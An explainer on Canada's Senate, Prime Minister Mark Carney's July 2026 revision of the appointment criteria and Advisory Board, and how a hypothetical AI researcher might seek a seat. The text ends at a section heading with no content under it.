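# Mark Carney's 2026 change to Canadian Senate appointments and AI expertise

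## What is the Canadian Senate, and who chooses its members?

The Senate, the upper house of Canada's Parliament, has 105 seats. The Governor General, who represents the King in Canada, appoints senators on the advice of the prime minister, and they may stay until they turn 75. The lower house, the House of Commons, has 343 elected members, and a government needs its support to stay in office. A bill becomes federal law only if both houses pass it.

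In July 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney changed the criteria for choosing senators, which press reports described as a way to bring knowledge of technology and artificial intelligence (AI) into Parliament. The potential effect depends on what senators can do with that knowledge and how freely a prime minister can choose them.

### Seats and powers

The politicians who drafted the Constitution Act, 1867 modelled the Senate on the British House of Lords. Unlike the Commons, where seats are distributed by population, the Senate gave each region the same number of seats so that smaller regions would still have a voice in federal law. *Canada's Senate* (The Canadian Press, 2026) lists the present distribution, which still follows that plan. Ontario and Quebec have 24 seats each. The Maritime provinces share another 24 (ten each for Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, four for Prince Edward Island),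 and the four western provinces have six each. Newfoundland and Labrador has six, and each of the three territories has one. New Brunswick therefore has more senators than British Columbia, despite having a small fraction of its population.

Senators used to hold their seats for life, but since 1965 they have had to retire at 75. They can still serve for decades. Patrick Brazeau, whom Prime Minister Stephen Harper appointed in 2009 at 34, may sit until 2049. Senators' tenure is deliberately long. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Reference re Senate Reform* (2014), the main judicial account of the Senate, that secure tenure lets senators speak their minds about the Commons' bills without fear of the consequences.

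On paper, the Senate has nearly the same powers as the House of Commons. Bills to tax or spend public money must start in the Commons, but senators may introduce other bills, and they may amend, delay or reject bills the Commons sends them. In 1978 the federal government introduced a bill to replace the Senate's veto over most legislation with a power only to delay it. Parliament never adopted the bill, and in 1980 the Supreme Court concluded that Parliament alone could not change the Senate's fundamental features, so the Senate still has its veto.

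Senators seldom use their power to block a government bill. The 1867 Act contains no procedure for breaking a deadlock between the houses. According to the Supreme Court, its drafters did not expect to need one because they assumed that unelected senators would confine themselves to reviewing legislation. John A. Macdonald, who became the first prime minister, promised in 1865 that an appointed house would never set itself "against the deliberate and understood wishes of the people". He described its work as "sober second thought", which is still the standard description.

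The Court's description of the Senate may be too modest. *Unsteady Architecture*, the political scientist Emmett Macfarlane's 2015 critique of the 2014 opinion, calls it somewhat simplistic and points to research that credits the chamber with more influence than people usually recognise. For a time, for example, senators examined draft bills before the government introduced them in the Commons. Their comments had an important effect on the drafting, which a count of defeated bills would largely miss.

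Senators more commonly change a law by amending it, but an amendment can fail at several stages. In November 2026 the Senate's national security committee finished studying Bill C-22, a government bill on "lawful access", or the authorities' access to people's electronic data, and adopted a number of amendments. The full Senate still had to debate and accept them, and an amended bill would then have to return to the Commons. In *Let the Senate Leader's cajoling begin*, the parliamentary journalist Dale Smith (2026) welcomed the amendments but expected them to fail. He predicted that the government's representative would persuade enough senators that sending the bill back was inconvenient, as had happened before. Smith has strong views about the bill, but his forecast does describe the usual pressure on senators, who can improve a bill in committee and then be asked by the government to pass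 it unchanged.

### Who may become a senator

Under section 24 of the 1867 Act, the Governor General "summons" qualified persons to the Senate, and under section 32 fills each vacancy with a "fit and qualified Person". By constitutional convention, a binding political custom that isn't written in those sections, the Governor General follows the prime minister's recommendation. For a long time, prime ministers could choose names however they liked. They could ask their staff or cabinet colleagues or, as Macfarlane pointed out, choose at random.

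The qualifications themselves are in section 23, which Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982* reproduces in its Victorian wording, complete with land held in "Free and Common Socage". In the plainer language of the Government of Canada's *Assessment criteria*, the page that sets out the tests for applicants, a senator must at the time of appointment:

- be at least 30 and under 75 years old;
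- be a Canadian citizen;
- live in the province or territory that the seat represents;
- own real property there with a net value of $4,000, and have a total net worth of at least $4,000.

The sum has not changed since 1867, when it was a lot of money. Today the rule excludes people who own no land, however wealthy they are. The preamble to Bill S-228, one attempt to remove the rule, described the property tests as "inconsistent with the democratic values of modern Canadian society".

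Every Senate seat belongs to a province or territory, so a candidate living in Toronto cannot fill a vacancy in Manitoba. Section 23 requires a senator to be resident in the province. According to the government's page, applicants also need two years of permanent residence there before applying, with documents to prove it. People temporarily away for work or study are exempt if they can show that they will be back by the time of appointment.

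Each of Quebec's 24 seats represents a separate electoral division, and a senator from Quebec must also either live in that division or own the qualifying property there. A Montrealer can meet this requirement for a distant division by buying a modest piece of land in it.

Section 23 sets no requirements for a candidate's skills, profession or politics. The merit criteria used since 2016 are all government policy, including the one Carney dropped, which required applicants to show that they would contribute in an independent and non-partisan way.

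### What a prime minister can change alone

Harper's Conservative government spent years trying to change how senators are chosen and how long they serve. A 2006 bill proposed renewable eight-year terms. A 2007 bill proposed national "consultative elections", and the prime minister would consider the winners when filling vacancies. A 2011 bill combined nine-year terms with elections run by the provinces. None passed, and in February 2013 the government asked the Supreme Court whether Parliament could make such changes by itself. This kind of request, for a legal opinion outside an ordinary lawsuit, is called a reference.

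In April 2014 the Court answered that Parliament could not make most of the changes alone. Under section 42 of the Constitution Act, 1982, changing "the method of selecting Senators" requires the agreement of both houses and of at least seven provinces with at least half the population of all the provinces. The government had argued that consultative elections would not change the method, because the prime minister could still ignore the winners. The judges thought this put form over substance. They reasoned that the elections were meant to give senators a popular mandate, and that no prime minister would lightly disregard the result of a costly campaign. Senators with such a mandate could claim the standing to block the Commons systematically, which would alter what the judges called the "architecture" of the Constitution. Term limits needed the same level of provincial consent, and abolishing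 the Senate would need the consent of every province.

Most of this reasoning does not apply to an advisory committee. The Court objected to the elections chiefly because they would give senators a popular mandate, which a committee does not do. If the committee's advice is not binding, the prime minister can still accept or reject its recommendations, and the Governor General's role does not change. The Court also limited its conclusions to the questions before it and declined to speculate about other reforms. A government can therefore create such a committee by executive order without a constitutional amendment, and a later government can change the order or the accompanying criteria in the same way.

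The Court did not spell any of that out, though, and one awkward passage in its opinion treats compiling lists from which prime ministers "would be expected to choose" as part of the method of selection. Macfarlane asked whether this covers every such list or only one produced by an election, and found no answer in the text. He thought there was probably an important difference between a process fixed in law, which tries to bind future prime ministers, and a committee that a prime minister consults informally, but he wondered whether that was hairsplitting. The legal scholar Sirota (2026) says the meaning of "architecture" is still the subject of considerable debate. This uncertainty matters most for reforms that restrict a prime minister's choice. Carney's removal of a criterion slightly widens that choice, and it is hard to see how that could need the consent of seven provinces when introducing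 the criterion did not.

### From patronage to the Advisory Board

For most of the Senate's history, prime ministers chose senators mostly for their past or expected service to the governing party, according to Thomas (2026) in *Where is Mark Carney going with Senate changes?* From 1989, Albertans tried to change this by voting in non-binding polls for the senators they wanted, and prime ministers appointed some of the winners. In the rest of the country, Senate seats remained a reward for party service.

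The Senate then suspended members over their expense claims, and one senator, Mike Duffy, stood trial on criminal charges before a judge acquitted him in 2016. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The Senate Reference* (2017) lists these scandals among the reasons that Senate reform became an active issue again. Harper stopped appointing senators in 2013, the year his reform plans went to the courts, and about two dozen seats were empty when he left office in 2015.

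In 2014 Justin Trudeau, who then led the Liberal Party in opposition, removed all senators from the Liberal caucus, the group in which the party's parliamentarians meet to decide tactics. He needed no law or provincial consent to do this because a party leader may decide who belongs to the caucus. He also promised to end patronage appointments.

As prime minister, Trudeau added a new way of finding candidates. On 19 January 2016 the cabinet, acting formally through the Governor General, created the Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments by order. The board gives the prime minister non-binding recommendations based on merit. Three federal members take part in every appointment, along with two members from each province or territory with a vacancy. In the first round, organisations proposed the candidates, and seven people became senators. From July 2016 anyone could apply. The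 Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments (2016) reported 2,757 applications in four weeks, and by that November Trudeau had recommended 21 more senators, all from names the board gave him.

Trudeau appointed 100 senators over his decade in office. They arrived without a party label and could join any Senate group (a recognised caucus or parliamentary group) that accepted them, or none. The Conservative caucus shrank from 41 senators in 2016 to 12 by July 2026, when it was the only group with a direct link to a party. The Independent Senators Group then had 40 members, the Canadian Senators Group 18 and the Progressive Senate Group 17. A Government Representative also replaced the government leader in the Senate. The Representative steers bills through the chamber and may attend cabinet meetings, but leads no caucus and cannot direct anyone's vote.

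Trudeau's appointment process reduced patronage but did not end it. The rules never barred people with a political past, and in his last years in office Trudeau chose several who had recently been involved in politics. The Canadian Press' *Carney says he'll consult Trudeau's committee on Senate picks* (2026) names the former Liberal member of Parliament Rodger Cuzner and the former Ontario Liberal politician Sandra Pupatello, and mentions prominent party donors. Conservatives had long argued that the process did not produce a truly independent Senate. The advisory board could not have stopped these appointments because its advice does not bind the prime minister.

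### The empty seats of 2026

When Carney won the April 2025 federal election, all 105 Senate seats were full. He then appointed nobody for more than a year. Retirements and resignations had emptied nine seats by the start of May 2026, five of them in Quebec, and six more senators were due to retire by the end of the year. A tenth seat fell vacant on 24 May.

The Advisory Board was emptier than the Senate, with 24 vacancies and five sitting members. Nova Scotia was the only province with representatives on it, and its website had stopped accepting applications. In April, a spokesman for the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, was asked how the next appointments would work and replied that the information would come "in due course".

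In The Canadian Press' *Senator says growing list of vacancies signals 'the end of an era'* (2026), Marilou McPhedran, an unaffiliated senator close to retirement, said the Board had already been "dismantled" and predicted a return to cronyism. Bernadette Clement, an independent senator, worried that the empty seats left the chamber with fewer regional perspectives, which she noticed most in committee. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, wanted more Conservatives appointed to the vacant seats.

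Carney gave his first direct answer on 6 May, at a news conference in Mirabel, near Montreal. He said he would appoint senators in due course and "take into account advice of the independent advisory committee" that Trudeau had set up. He did not say whether he would first fill the committee's empty seats. The committee then had no members from Quebec to advise him on the province's five vacancies.

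## What did Carney change in July 2026, and does the new text mention AI?

Two months after the news conference in Mirabel, Carney filled his first Senate seats and changed the criteria for filling the rest. His office announced both on 7 July 2026 in a news release about "modernising" the appointment process. The words "artificial intelligence" appear once in the release, in a description of the four new senators, but not in the criteria that the government then published for future applicants.

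### The announcement of 7 July

The release from the Prime Minister of Canada set out four decisions:

- The government was widening the criteria for applicants. Recruitment would put an added focus on people who know "key Canadian strategic industries, regulatory frameworks, and emerging social and economic affairs".
- It was removing the non-partisanship criterion.
- It would establish a new Advisory Board "in the coming days" and open applications to all Canadians some weeks later.
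- Carney had chosen Richard Martel and Thomas Pitfield for Quebec, Rodney Ouellette for New Brunswick and Geeta Tucker for Manitoba, subject to a check of their constitutional qualifications.

Martel was a sitting Conservative member of the House of Commons, and Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary. By 12 July, when CJME radio carried a Canadian Press explainer on the Senate, Tucker and Ouellette were on the list of senators, but Martel and Pitfield had yet to take their seats. Six vacancies would remain after the four appointments, and the government expected five more by the end of the year. That would give Carney eleven more seats to fill, about a tenth of the chamber.

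The government said it wanted new expertise so that the Senate could deal with the problems that will shape Canada's future. It said it dropped the non-partisanship criterion to recognise the "valuable contributions" of people who had served in elected office or other partisan roles, because they know how governments and legislatures work. Both reasons are sensible, if incomplete. A former member of Parliament, for example, has an advantage in learning the many procedures a new senator needs to know.

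The release is less clear about what the government wants senators to do with their knowledge. Two passages describe them as helping to "advance" ambitious legislation, a role that suits a government better than sober second thought. But in one of those passages the government also promises "scrutiny and rigour", and Carney's closing statement describes the Senate as a place where Canadians scrutinise and debate bills as well as pass them.

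The announcement was also short. The blogger noahzon, in *Senate reform by press release*, counted 630 words and found no background document apart from biographies of the appointees. Carney's office issued eight releases that Tuesday, including this one, while he was in Ankara for a NATO summit. Trudeau had put his plan in the Liberals' 2015 election platform, but the party's 2025 platform did not mention the Senate. noahzon suspected that the "modernising" might mostly be a way for Carney to look different from Trudeau. That is a guess about motive, but the complaint about detail is fair, because the release did not explain how the Advisory Board should weigh the new kinds of expertise.

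### The criteria before and after

The Government of Canada later posted revised assessment criteria on its website. The table compares them with the previous version.

| Part of the criteria | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional requirements | Age, citizenship, property and residence | No change |
| Opening merit test | "Non-partisanship": applicants show that their contribution would be "independent and non-partisan" | "Independence": applicants show that their contribution would be independent |
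| Political activity | Applicants must disclose it, but past activity does not disqualify them | Nothing |
| Knowledge | "Solid knowledge" of the legislative process and the Constitution | "Strong understanding" of the same subjects |
| Personal qualities | Ethics, integrity and an ability to contribute on subjects beyond one's own field | No change in substance |
| Qualifications | At least one of: long experience in the legislative process and public service; a long record of community service; outstanding achievement in a profession or field | The same three options |
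| Emerging challenges | Nothing | A new consideration favouring expertise on emerging issues |
| Gender, Indigenous and minority representation | A goal of gender balance, and priority for Indigenous, linguistic, minority and ethnic communities | No change in substance |
| Bilingualism | An asset | An asset |

Most of the edits are cosmetic, such as replacing "solid knowledge" of the Constitution with "strong understanding". The new text also has a few slips, such as "in the their profession", which suggest a hurried revision. The substantive changes are the removal of the non-partisanship criterion and its disclosure rule, and the new line on emerging challenges.

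The old non-partisanship criterion concerned how applicants would behave in the Senate and explicitly allowed past political activity. It had not kept out Cuzner or Pupatello, and noahzon's list of similar appointments under Trudeau also includes Tony Ince and Victor Boudreau. Long experience in the legislative process was already one of the three qualifications, so the old criteria gave credit for the same knowledge that the government cited as its reason for changing them.

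Removing it still makes a difference because applicants no longer have to persuade the Board that they would leave party politics behind. They must still show independence, but the criteria do not define the word. It could mean independence from the government, a party or business interests, and a loyal party member might honestly claim to think independently. Martel was expected to sit as an independent despite coming directly from the Conservative caucus.

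The end of the disclosure rule has attracted less notice but may matter as much. An applicant's curriculum vitae will show that they were a cabinet minister, but it need not show years of donations or volunteer work for a party. The Board therefore has less information for judging applicants' independence than it had when it also judged their non-partisanship.

### What the emerging challenges consideration requires

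Under the new line, the Board considers applicants with a view to "greater expertise in the Senate on the emerging issues and challenges facing Canada". The line omits the three areas in the press release. It does not name strategic industries or regulatory frameworks, and neither AI nor technology appears anywhere in the criteria.

AI fits the description, but so do an ageing population, Arctic defence and the cost of housing. A Board could follow the line for years without shortlisting anybody who works on AI. Vague wording has an advantage, because senators can sit for decades and a list of technologies that seemed urgent in 2026 would become outdated. But it leaves the choice of subjects to the Board and then to the prime minister.

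The line also has less force than the merit tests because it comes under the heading "Additional considerations". Under the criteria, applicants "must" demonstrate independence, knowledge of the Constitution, good character and at least one of the three qualifications, and the Board should not recommend anyone who fails any of these. An additional consideration can only help the Board choose among people who have passed. A brilliant machine-learning researcher who knows nothing about how Parliament works should therefore fail, however much the Senate needs the expertise, and a retired judge can pass every test without ever having thought about AI.

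The application form follows the same division. The Government of Canada's *How to apply* requires the cover letter to contain one statement on the applicant's knowledge, personal qualities and qualifications, and another on independence. Applicants do not have to write about emerging challenges, but an AI expert can raise the subject as evidence of professional achievement.

Emerging expertise has the weakest backing of the additional considerations. The government used the phrase "priority consideration" for Indigenous peoples and linguistic, minority and ethnic communities, but not for expertise. The Board's terms of reference, the order that sets out its job, also include an instruction to support gender balance and the representation of those communities when drawing up a list, but no similar instruction about expertise. The Board has to consider the new line only under its general duty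 to apply the prime minister's criteria fairly and consistently.

The change is also less of a departure from earlier practice than the press release implied. An AI scientist could already qualify under the 2016 rules through outstanding achievement in their field. In its report for November 2023 to January 2025, the Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments said it was already considering applicants' professional backgrounds and expertise so that candidates would complement sitting senators. The 2026 criteria give the Board an official reason to prefer, among good candidates, one who understands something new.

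### Seven names instead of five

The government also revised the terms of reference. Under the old version, which the Board attached to its 2025 report, members gave the prime minister five names for each vacancy. The Government of Canada's *Terms of reference for the Advisory Board* now require seven. Both versions let the prime minister combine the lists for a province, so with three vacancies in Ontario he could now choose from 21 people instead of 15.

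A longer list helps unusual candidates, because a Board that might fill five places with well-rounded public figures has room for a specialist if it gets two more. But each added name also gives the prime minister more choice and the Board less influence. In the 2023–2025 round, the Board listed its candidates alphabetically rather than ranking them, so the list did not show the prime minister which ones it preferred.

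The new terms also no longer say that the Board's public reports may include recommendations for improving the process. They do not forbid such recommendations, but if members found the emerging challenges consideration too vague to apply, they would no longer have an express invitation to say so publicly. The Board must still report publicly on how it carried out its mandate, its costs and the applications it received.

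The deadline for that report may have become looser too. The report used to be due three months after the Board submitted its names in each appointment process, but is now due three months after the Board has submitted names for all the vacancies it was asked to work on. Read literally, this means a delay in one province could hold up the report for the whole country. This may make little practical difference, since the Board's last report under the old terms already covered fifteen months of work in several provinces.

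The other changes mostly tidy the text. The government removed the special arrangements for the first five appointments of 2016, including a duty to consult outside groups, and added a duty to examine applications received through the open process.

The terms still describe the Board itself as "an independent and non-partisan body", but the government's summary of them no longer does. The older version of that summary, the Government of Canada's *Mandate and members*, used the full phrase and described the criteria as ensuring "non-partisanship" in the Senate. The current version describes both the Board and the Senate that the criteria are meant to produce only as "independent". The terms of reference are the governing text, so the Board's own duty has not changed. Its members must judge impartially and follow the rules on political activity for public office holders, but applicants may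 be partisan to any degree, provided they are independent.

That duty applies to members' conduct and does not bar people who have held political roles. James Cowan, a member for Nova Scotia, once led the Liberal caucus in the Senate. Joy MacPhail of British Columbia is a former deputy premier, and Susan Sullivan of Newfoundland and Labrador is a former provincial cabinet minister.

Morrison (2026), in *Feds announce new members of reformed Senate advisory board*, reported on 15 July that the government had named almost a dozen people to the Board but kept its structure from the Trudeau years, although the press release called the Board "new". Three federal members consider every vacancy. The chair, François Rolland, is a retired judge who had been a federal member since 2018. Melissa Blake, a former mayor, also stayed on. The third seat went to Sabi Marwah, a former bank executive who sat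 in the Senate from 2016 to 2023.

### When the changes took effect

Under its terms of reference, the Board must apply "the criteria provided by the Prime Minister", so Carney could change the criteria by himself. The terms themselves come from the cabinet, which approved the first version in the 2016 order that created the Board, PC 2016-0011, and updated them in 2023 to let members serve longer. Going from five names to seven should therefore have taken another order.

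The date of that order is uncertain because the government's web page reproduces the new terms without an order number or adoption date. The only date on the page, 25 August 2026, is for the page itself. The seven-name rule was therefore published by late August, and it may be older.

In its 7 July release, the government said it "is also removing" the non-partisanship criterion, but noahzon, writing that day, quoted the old wording as current, so the announcement came before the new text. The revised text probably followed within weeks, because the application instructions, which require only a statement of independence, use 15 July and 1 August 2026 as sample dates for naming files.

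The delay probably didn't affect any applicants. The Board had stopped taking applications by May, and CJME's explainer reported 28 vacancies on it on 12 July. A full Board has 29 seats, three federal and two for each of the thirteen provinces and territories, so it seems to have had one member left. According to noahzon, Carney chose the four senators named on 7 July without the Board's advice. The assessment criteria guide the Board, not the prime minister, so those four did not have to meet either version.

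### How AI became the headline

The sentence about AI in the press release comes directly after the names of the four new senators, whom Carney had already chosen. It describes them as having experience in technology, artificial intelligence, business and finance, and also in health care, regulation and the work of Parliament. The passage on future recruitment, near the start of the release, has a separate list of subjects that does not include AI.

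The first reporters to cover the release treated it as a story about party politics. CP24's *PM Carney poaches Conservative MP in latest batch of Senate appointments* (2026) presented the change as a break with Trudeau's attempt to take politics out of the process. Singh's *Carney removes non-partisanship criterion for Senate appointments* (2026), published the same day by the legal news service Law360, led with the same point. CJME's explainer five days later repeated the government's three areas of expertise and did not mention AI.

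When reporters in Ankara asked about Pitfield on 8 July, Carney brought up technology himself. He called Pitfield an entrepreneur and philanthropist with strong knowledge of technology, and said the Senate needs people with different areas of expertise (Duggan, 2026, *Carney defends appointment of his principal secretary to Senate*). This is good evidence that Carney considers technical knowledge useful in a senator, but he was defending one appointment, and his remarks added nothing to the criteria for later applicants.

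The claim that the change was meant to bring in AI expertise appeared on 14 July in Global Government Forum's *Canadian prime minister Mark Carney modernises Senate appointments* (2026). The full headline gave the purpose as getting "AI and tech skills into legislature". The article reported that the government was urging people to apply if they had skills in technology, AI, business, finance, healthcare, regulation or parliamentary affairs. The release lists the same subjects in the same order, but to describe the four appointees. Global Government Forum had turned a description of the people chosen into a call for applicants. It also mentioned the five vacancies expected later in the year but not the six that were already open.

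The article's reading has some basis. The government introduced the four senators as examples of the expertise it had just said it wanted, and it put technology and AI first when it described them. A reader could reasonably infer that an application from an AI expert would be welcome. But the release does not single out AI experts as people who should apply, and it mentions AI only once, alongside business, finance and health care. When the government rewrote the criteria, it used the broader phrase "emerging issues and challenges."

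## How would an AI expert get a Senate seat under the new process?

An AI expert can apply for a Senate seat through the Advisory Board, which may put her on a list for the prime minister, or the prime minister can choose her without involving the Board. Carney chose his first four senators the second way. Most AI experts do not know the prime minister, so the Board is their realistic route.

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, is a 48-year-old Canadian citizen and a professor of computer science in Waterloo, Ontario, where she has lived for six years. She tests the AI systems that hospitals use to read scans, and she has written roughly a hundred papers. She has never worked in government, speaks little French and rents her house. At the end of October 2026, three of Ontario's 24 Senate seats were empty, and another Ontario senator must retire in April 2027.

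### The application

Petrie does not have to wait for a vacancy. According to the Government of Canada's *Questions and answers*, people can apply at any time of year, and the government keeps each application for two years. She can update her documents during that time, but doing so doesn't extend it. Other people and organisations may also nominate her. If the Board has set a date to start reviewing Ontario applications, she should apply before then, because its members may leave later applications for the next round.

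An AI expert may apply only in the province where she lives. The Government of Canada asks for a curriculum vitae, a cover letter, three reference letters and a form consenting to a background check.

The curriculum vitae can be up to 1,500 words long, with no attachments. A list of a hundred papers would use up most of that, so Petrie has to pick a few and explain why they matter. An outstanding professional record is enough to meet the qualifications requirement. Her AI expertise may then put her ahead of an equally accomplished applicant from a more familiar field, because of the emerging challenges consideration.

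The cover letter, also limited to 1,500 words, is harder for a scientist. In the first part she must show that she has the required knowledge, personal qualities and qualifications, and her research doesn't show that she understands the Constitution or how a bill becomes law. If she has testified before a parliamentary committee or helped a ministry draft rules on health data, she should say so. Senators also vote on subjects such as criminal law and fisheries, so she has to show that she could contribute outside her field, and a letter entirely about AI would weaken her case.

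In the second part, she must show that she would be independent. If an AI company funds her laboratory, she would be wise to address that.

Each reference letter can be up to 1,000 words. The referee must have known Petrie for at least five years and cannot be a close relative, and the government encourages applicants to find referees in their own province. That could be difficult for an AI researcher whose closest collaborators are recent or work abroad. Petrie probably needs one scientist who can explain her work to a lay reader and two people who have seen her do something other than research.

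AI experts must meet the same constitutional requirements as anyone else. Petrie is old enough, a citizen and a long-standing resident. A colleague who moved to Waterloo from California last year would normally have to wait to meet the two-year residence requirement. Petrie rents, but she needs the required $4,000 of real property only by the time of her appointment, so she can apply now and buy it later.

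Her profession also doesn't help with the Government of Canada's other considerations. The priority for Indigenous peoples and for linguistic, minority and ethnic communities depends on whom an applicant represents. As a woman, she might benefit from the goal of gender balance. Her weak French would put her behind many competitors. In the last round with published figures, 47% of Ontario's applicants reported at least functional bilingualism.

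### Who would read it

Petrie's application would go to the three federal members and the two from Ontario: a retired judge, a former mayor, a retired bank executive, a political scientist who runs a university, and a dairy farmer.

By 11 September the Government of Canada listed 15 members:

| Seats | Members | Main background |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | François Rolland (chair), Melissa Blake, Sabi Marwah | Judge; mayor; bank executive and senator |
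| British Columbia | Carol Lee, Joy MacPhail | Business and philanthropy; provincial politics |
| Manitoba | Bram Strain, Connie Walker | Public administration; nursing and charity management |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Susan Sullivan, James Igloliorte | Teaching and provincial politics; judge |
| Nova Scotia | James Cowan, Kim West | Law and the Senate; communications and executive recruitment |
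| Ontario | Wisdom Tettey, Deborah Whale | Political science and university leadership; farming |
| Quebec | Christina Smith, Denis Soulières | Municipal politics and corporate affairs; cancer medicine |

None of the Board members' biographies mentions work on AI. The biographies are short and selective, so a member may know more about AI than they show, but nobody seems to have joined the Board for that knowledge.

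The two members with the most relevant experience, Soulières and Cowan, would not read Petrie's application because they consider only candidates from Quebec and Nova Scotia, respectively. Soulières has published more than 275 scientific papers and could judge a research record. As a senator, Cowan was a driving force behind the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which prevents the misuse of information from genetic tests, so he has seen a legislature deal with a new technology. Tettey is the only academic among Petrie's five readers, and he researches media, politics and identity.

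The board members who read an AI expert's application are better equipped to test what she knows about Parliament. As a senator, Marwah chaired the committee that runs the chamber's internal affairs. *The Honourable François Rolland Appointed Chair of the Independent Advisory Board* (Langlois, 2026) credits Rolland with a deep understanding of parliamentary and legislative processes. Langlois is his own law firm, but he has also read a great many applications in his eight years as a federal member of the board.

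A five-person panel can't include a specialist in every field. Its members can recognise an eminent scientist without understanding the science, but they will have to rely on signs such as prizes, senior posts and references. This favours a well-known professor or company founder over an engineer whose best work is confidential or hard to explain.

The Board could ask outside AI specialists for help, since its terms of reference let members travel to meet "individuals or groups as part of their consultations". Members must keep information about candidates confidential, so they could more easily ask a specialist what good work in AI looks like than whether Petrie's work is good. The cost would be small. Ordinary members receive $375 to $450 a day and the chair $550 to $650, and the Board expected total costs of $514,936 in 2024–25, about four-fifths of which was for its secretariat in the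 Privy Council Office.

### Where there is nobody to read it

Both Board seats were still vacant in September for Alberta, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island, Saskatchewan and each of the three territories. These vacancies matter less than they might seem to, because the six provinces with members are the ones that still had an empty Senate seat after Carney's four July appointments or had a senator due to retire by the end of the year.

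Two of Saskatchewan's six Senate seats have since become vacant, after one senator died on 31 July and another resigned on 18 October. An AI researcher in Saskatoon could apply, and the government would keep the application, but the Board could not review it until the province had Board members.

Edmonton is one of Canada's main centres of AI research, but all six of Alberta's Senate seats are full, and none of the senators in them has to retire before October 2031. Unless one leaves early, an outstanding researcher there cannot get a seat for five years, while a less accomplished one in Ontario could be considered for three vacant seats. The Board can't change this, because the residence rule is in the Constitution.

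### From a pile of applications to a list of seven

In its report on November 2023 to January 2025, the Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments said its federal members read every application and its provincial members read those from their own province. After reviewing the applications individually, the members for each province met and agreed on a list by consensus. The terms of reference allow interviews but don't require them.

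At the present word limits, one application can run to 6,000 words, so the 236 applications from Ontario in that period would total up to 1.4 million words. Petrie should assume that her readers will be tired and put the point of her research in the first paragraph.

Conflicts of interest could also affect which Board members take part. If Petrie taught at Carleton University, where Tettey is president, Tettey would have to declare any relationship, gift or hospitality that could reasonably look like a conflict. The Board would then decide whether he should withdraw. If he did, the other four could continue, since the Board needs only three members.

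For Ontario's three empty seats, the panel would have to agree on 21 names. In the last round, the Board sent the prime minister each candidate's documents and a synopsis of the candidate's merits. For an AI expert, that synopsis may be the only account of her work that the prime minister reads, and people outside her field will have written it.

### The odds

The Board assessed 791 applications in the fifteen months covered by its report, and the largest share, 236, came from Ontario. If 236 people competed for the three seats now vacant, 21 of them, or about 9%, would reach the list. If the prime minister chose only from that list, an average applicant would have about a 1.3% chance of a seat.

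Applicants had somewhat better odds in the recent past. Seven new Ontario senators took office between December 2023 and March 2025. If all seven came from those 236 applications, about one applicant in 34 succeeded. But the report does not show which applications led to appointments, and some of the seven may have come from an earlier list.

The report breaks down the applicants by sex, ethnicity, disability, language and other characteristics, but not by profession, so it can't be used to work out the odds for an AI expert. Members considered professional backgrounds, so they had some of this information but did not publish it. Nobody outside the process can tell how many applicants had AI expertise or how many of those reached a list. If no AI experts applied, a shortage of AI knowledge in the Senate would be a recruitment problem, and new wording in the criteria would do little to fix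 it.

The figures have other weaknesses:

- They predate the 2026 criteria and the longer lists.
- The Board considered applications from the previous two years, so 236 is not a count of new applicants in the period.
- The report leaves Nunavut out of its data for privacy reasons. The figures for the eight provinces add up to exactly 791, so the total seems to exclude Nunavut too.
- Demand varies a great deal. In four weeks in 2016 the Board received more than three times as many applications as it assessed in these fifteen months. The publicity in July may have brought in more people.

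The Board can attract particular kinds of applicants through outreach. Between February and December 2024, it contacted more than 2,400 organisations and asked them to encourage good candidates to apply. Writing to AI research institutes and engineering societies would take little effort and would probably put more AI experts on the lists than the emerging challenges consideration would alone.

### What the prime minister can do alone

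If the Board puts Petrie on its list, the prime minister may consider her for any of the three Ontario seats, or for none. If he chooses her, officials check her security record and constitutional qualifications, and he then recommends her to the Governor General. If he doesn't, she may never learn she was on the list, because the government gives no feedback or updates on applications and the Board contacts only those it selects for further consideration. Her application stays available for later vacancies until its two years run out.

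The prime minister also controls much of what happens before he receives a list. Under the Government of Canada's terms of reference, the Board meets only at his request. He provides the criteria, and he sets the deadline for the Board's lists and can change it. He also recommends Board members to the cabinet, which appoints them. If Carney wanted AI experts, he could name AI in the criteria or recommend a Board member who has worked in the field.

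Carney can also leave the Board idle. It had become "largely dormant" under him before July, Morrison wrote in *Feds announce new members of Senate appointments advisory board* (2026). One of the Ontario seats that Petrie could fill has been empty since November 2025.

Carney can also appoint senators the Board did not recommend. The government's page for applicants mentions security and constitutional checks for "persons designated by the Prime Minister" as well as for those the Board recommends, so officials expect some senators to be appointed without its recommendation. Trudeau never bypassed the Board. When he made his last appointments in March 2025, the Prime Minister's Office stated that the Board had recommended all 100 of his senators. noahzon called guidance to an advisory committee a "pretty weak link" to the makeup of the Senate, and Carney's decision to begin with four people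 he chose himself supports that view.

The direct route is much easier for an AI expert whom the prime minister already knows. She needs no references and does not have to persuade a panel that she understands the legislative process. She only has to meet the constitutional requirements and pass the background checks, so Petrie would still have to buy $4,000 worth of property in Ontario. The direct route can also be quick. Two of the four people Carney named on 7 July became senators two days later, though the last of the four waited until 18 September.

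By the end of October 2026 those four were still Carney's only appointments, and 13 seats were empty. Nobody had yet become a senator through the reconstituted Board.

### When the Board must next report

The Board's next report is due within three months after it submits the last of its names. Outsiders can't work out the due date because the Board keeps its meetings and recommendations confidential. The terms require the report to be public but set no deadline for publishing it.

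The report does not have to break down applicants by profession. The Board could add this breakdown if the groups were large enough to protect applicants' privacy. Readers could then see for the first time how many applicants work in AI.

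## How much AI expertise do Carney's appointees have?

Of the four senators Carney named on 7 July, only Thomas Pitfield has a public record of work on AI, mostly policy advice to Carney. The other three are a cancer researcher, an accountant and a hockey coach who became a member of Parliament. Their official biographies do not mention AI.

The government's list of the experience the appointees would bring was therefore accurate for the group as a whole, but most members did not have all of it. Pitfield brings the experience in technology and AI, Tucker in business, finance and regulation, Ouellette in health care, and Martel in parliamentary affairs.

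A senator can gain AI expertise by building or testing AI systems, using them at work, or writing or enforcing rules for them. A job at a technology company is weaker evidence of expertise, because some employees, such as accountants, may know no more about the company's products than its customers do.

### Thomas Pitfield

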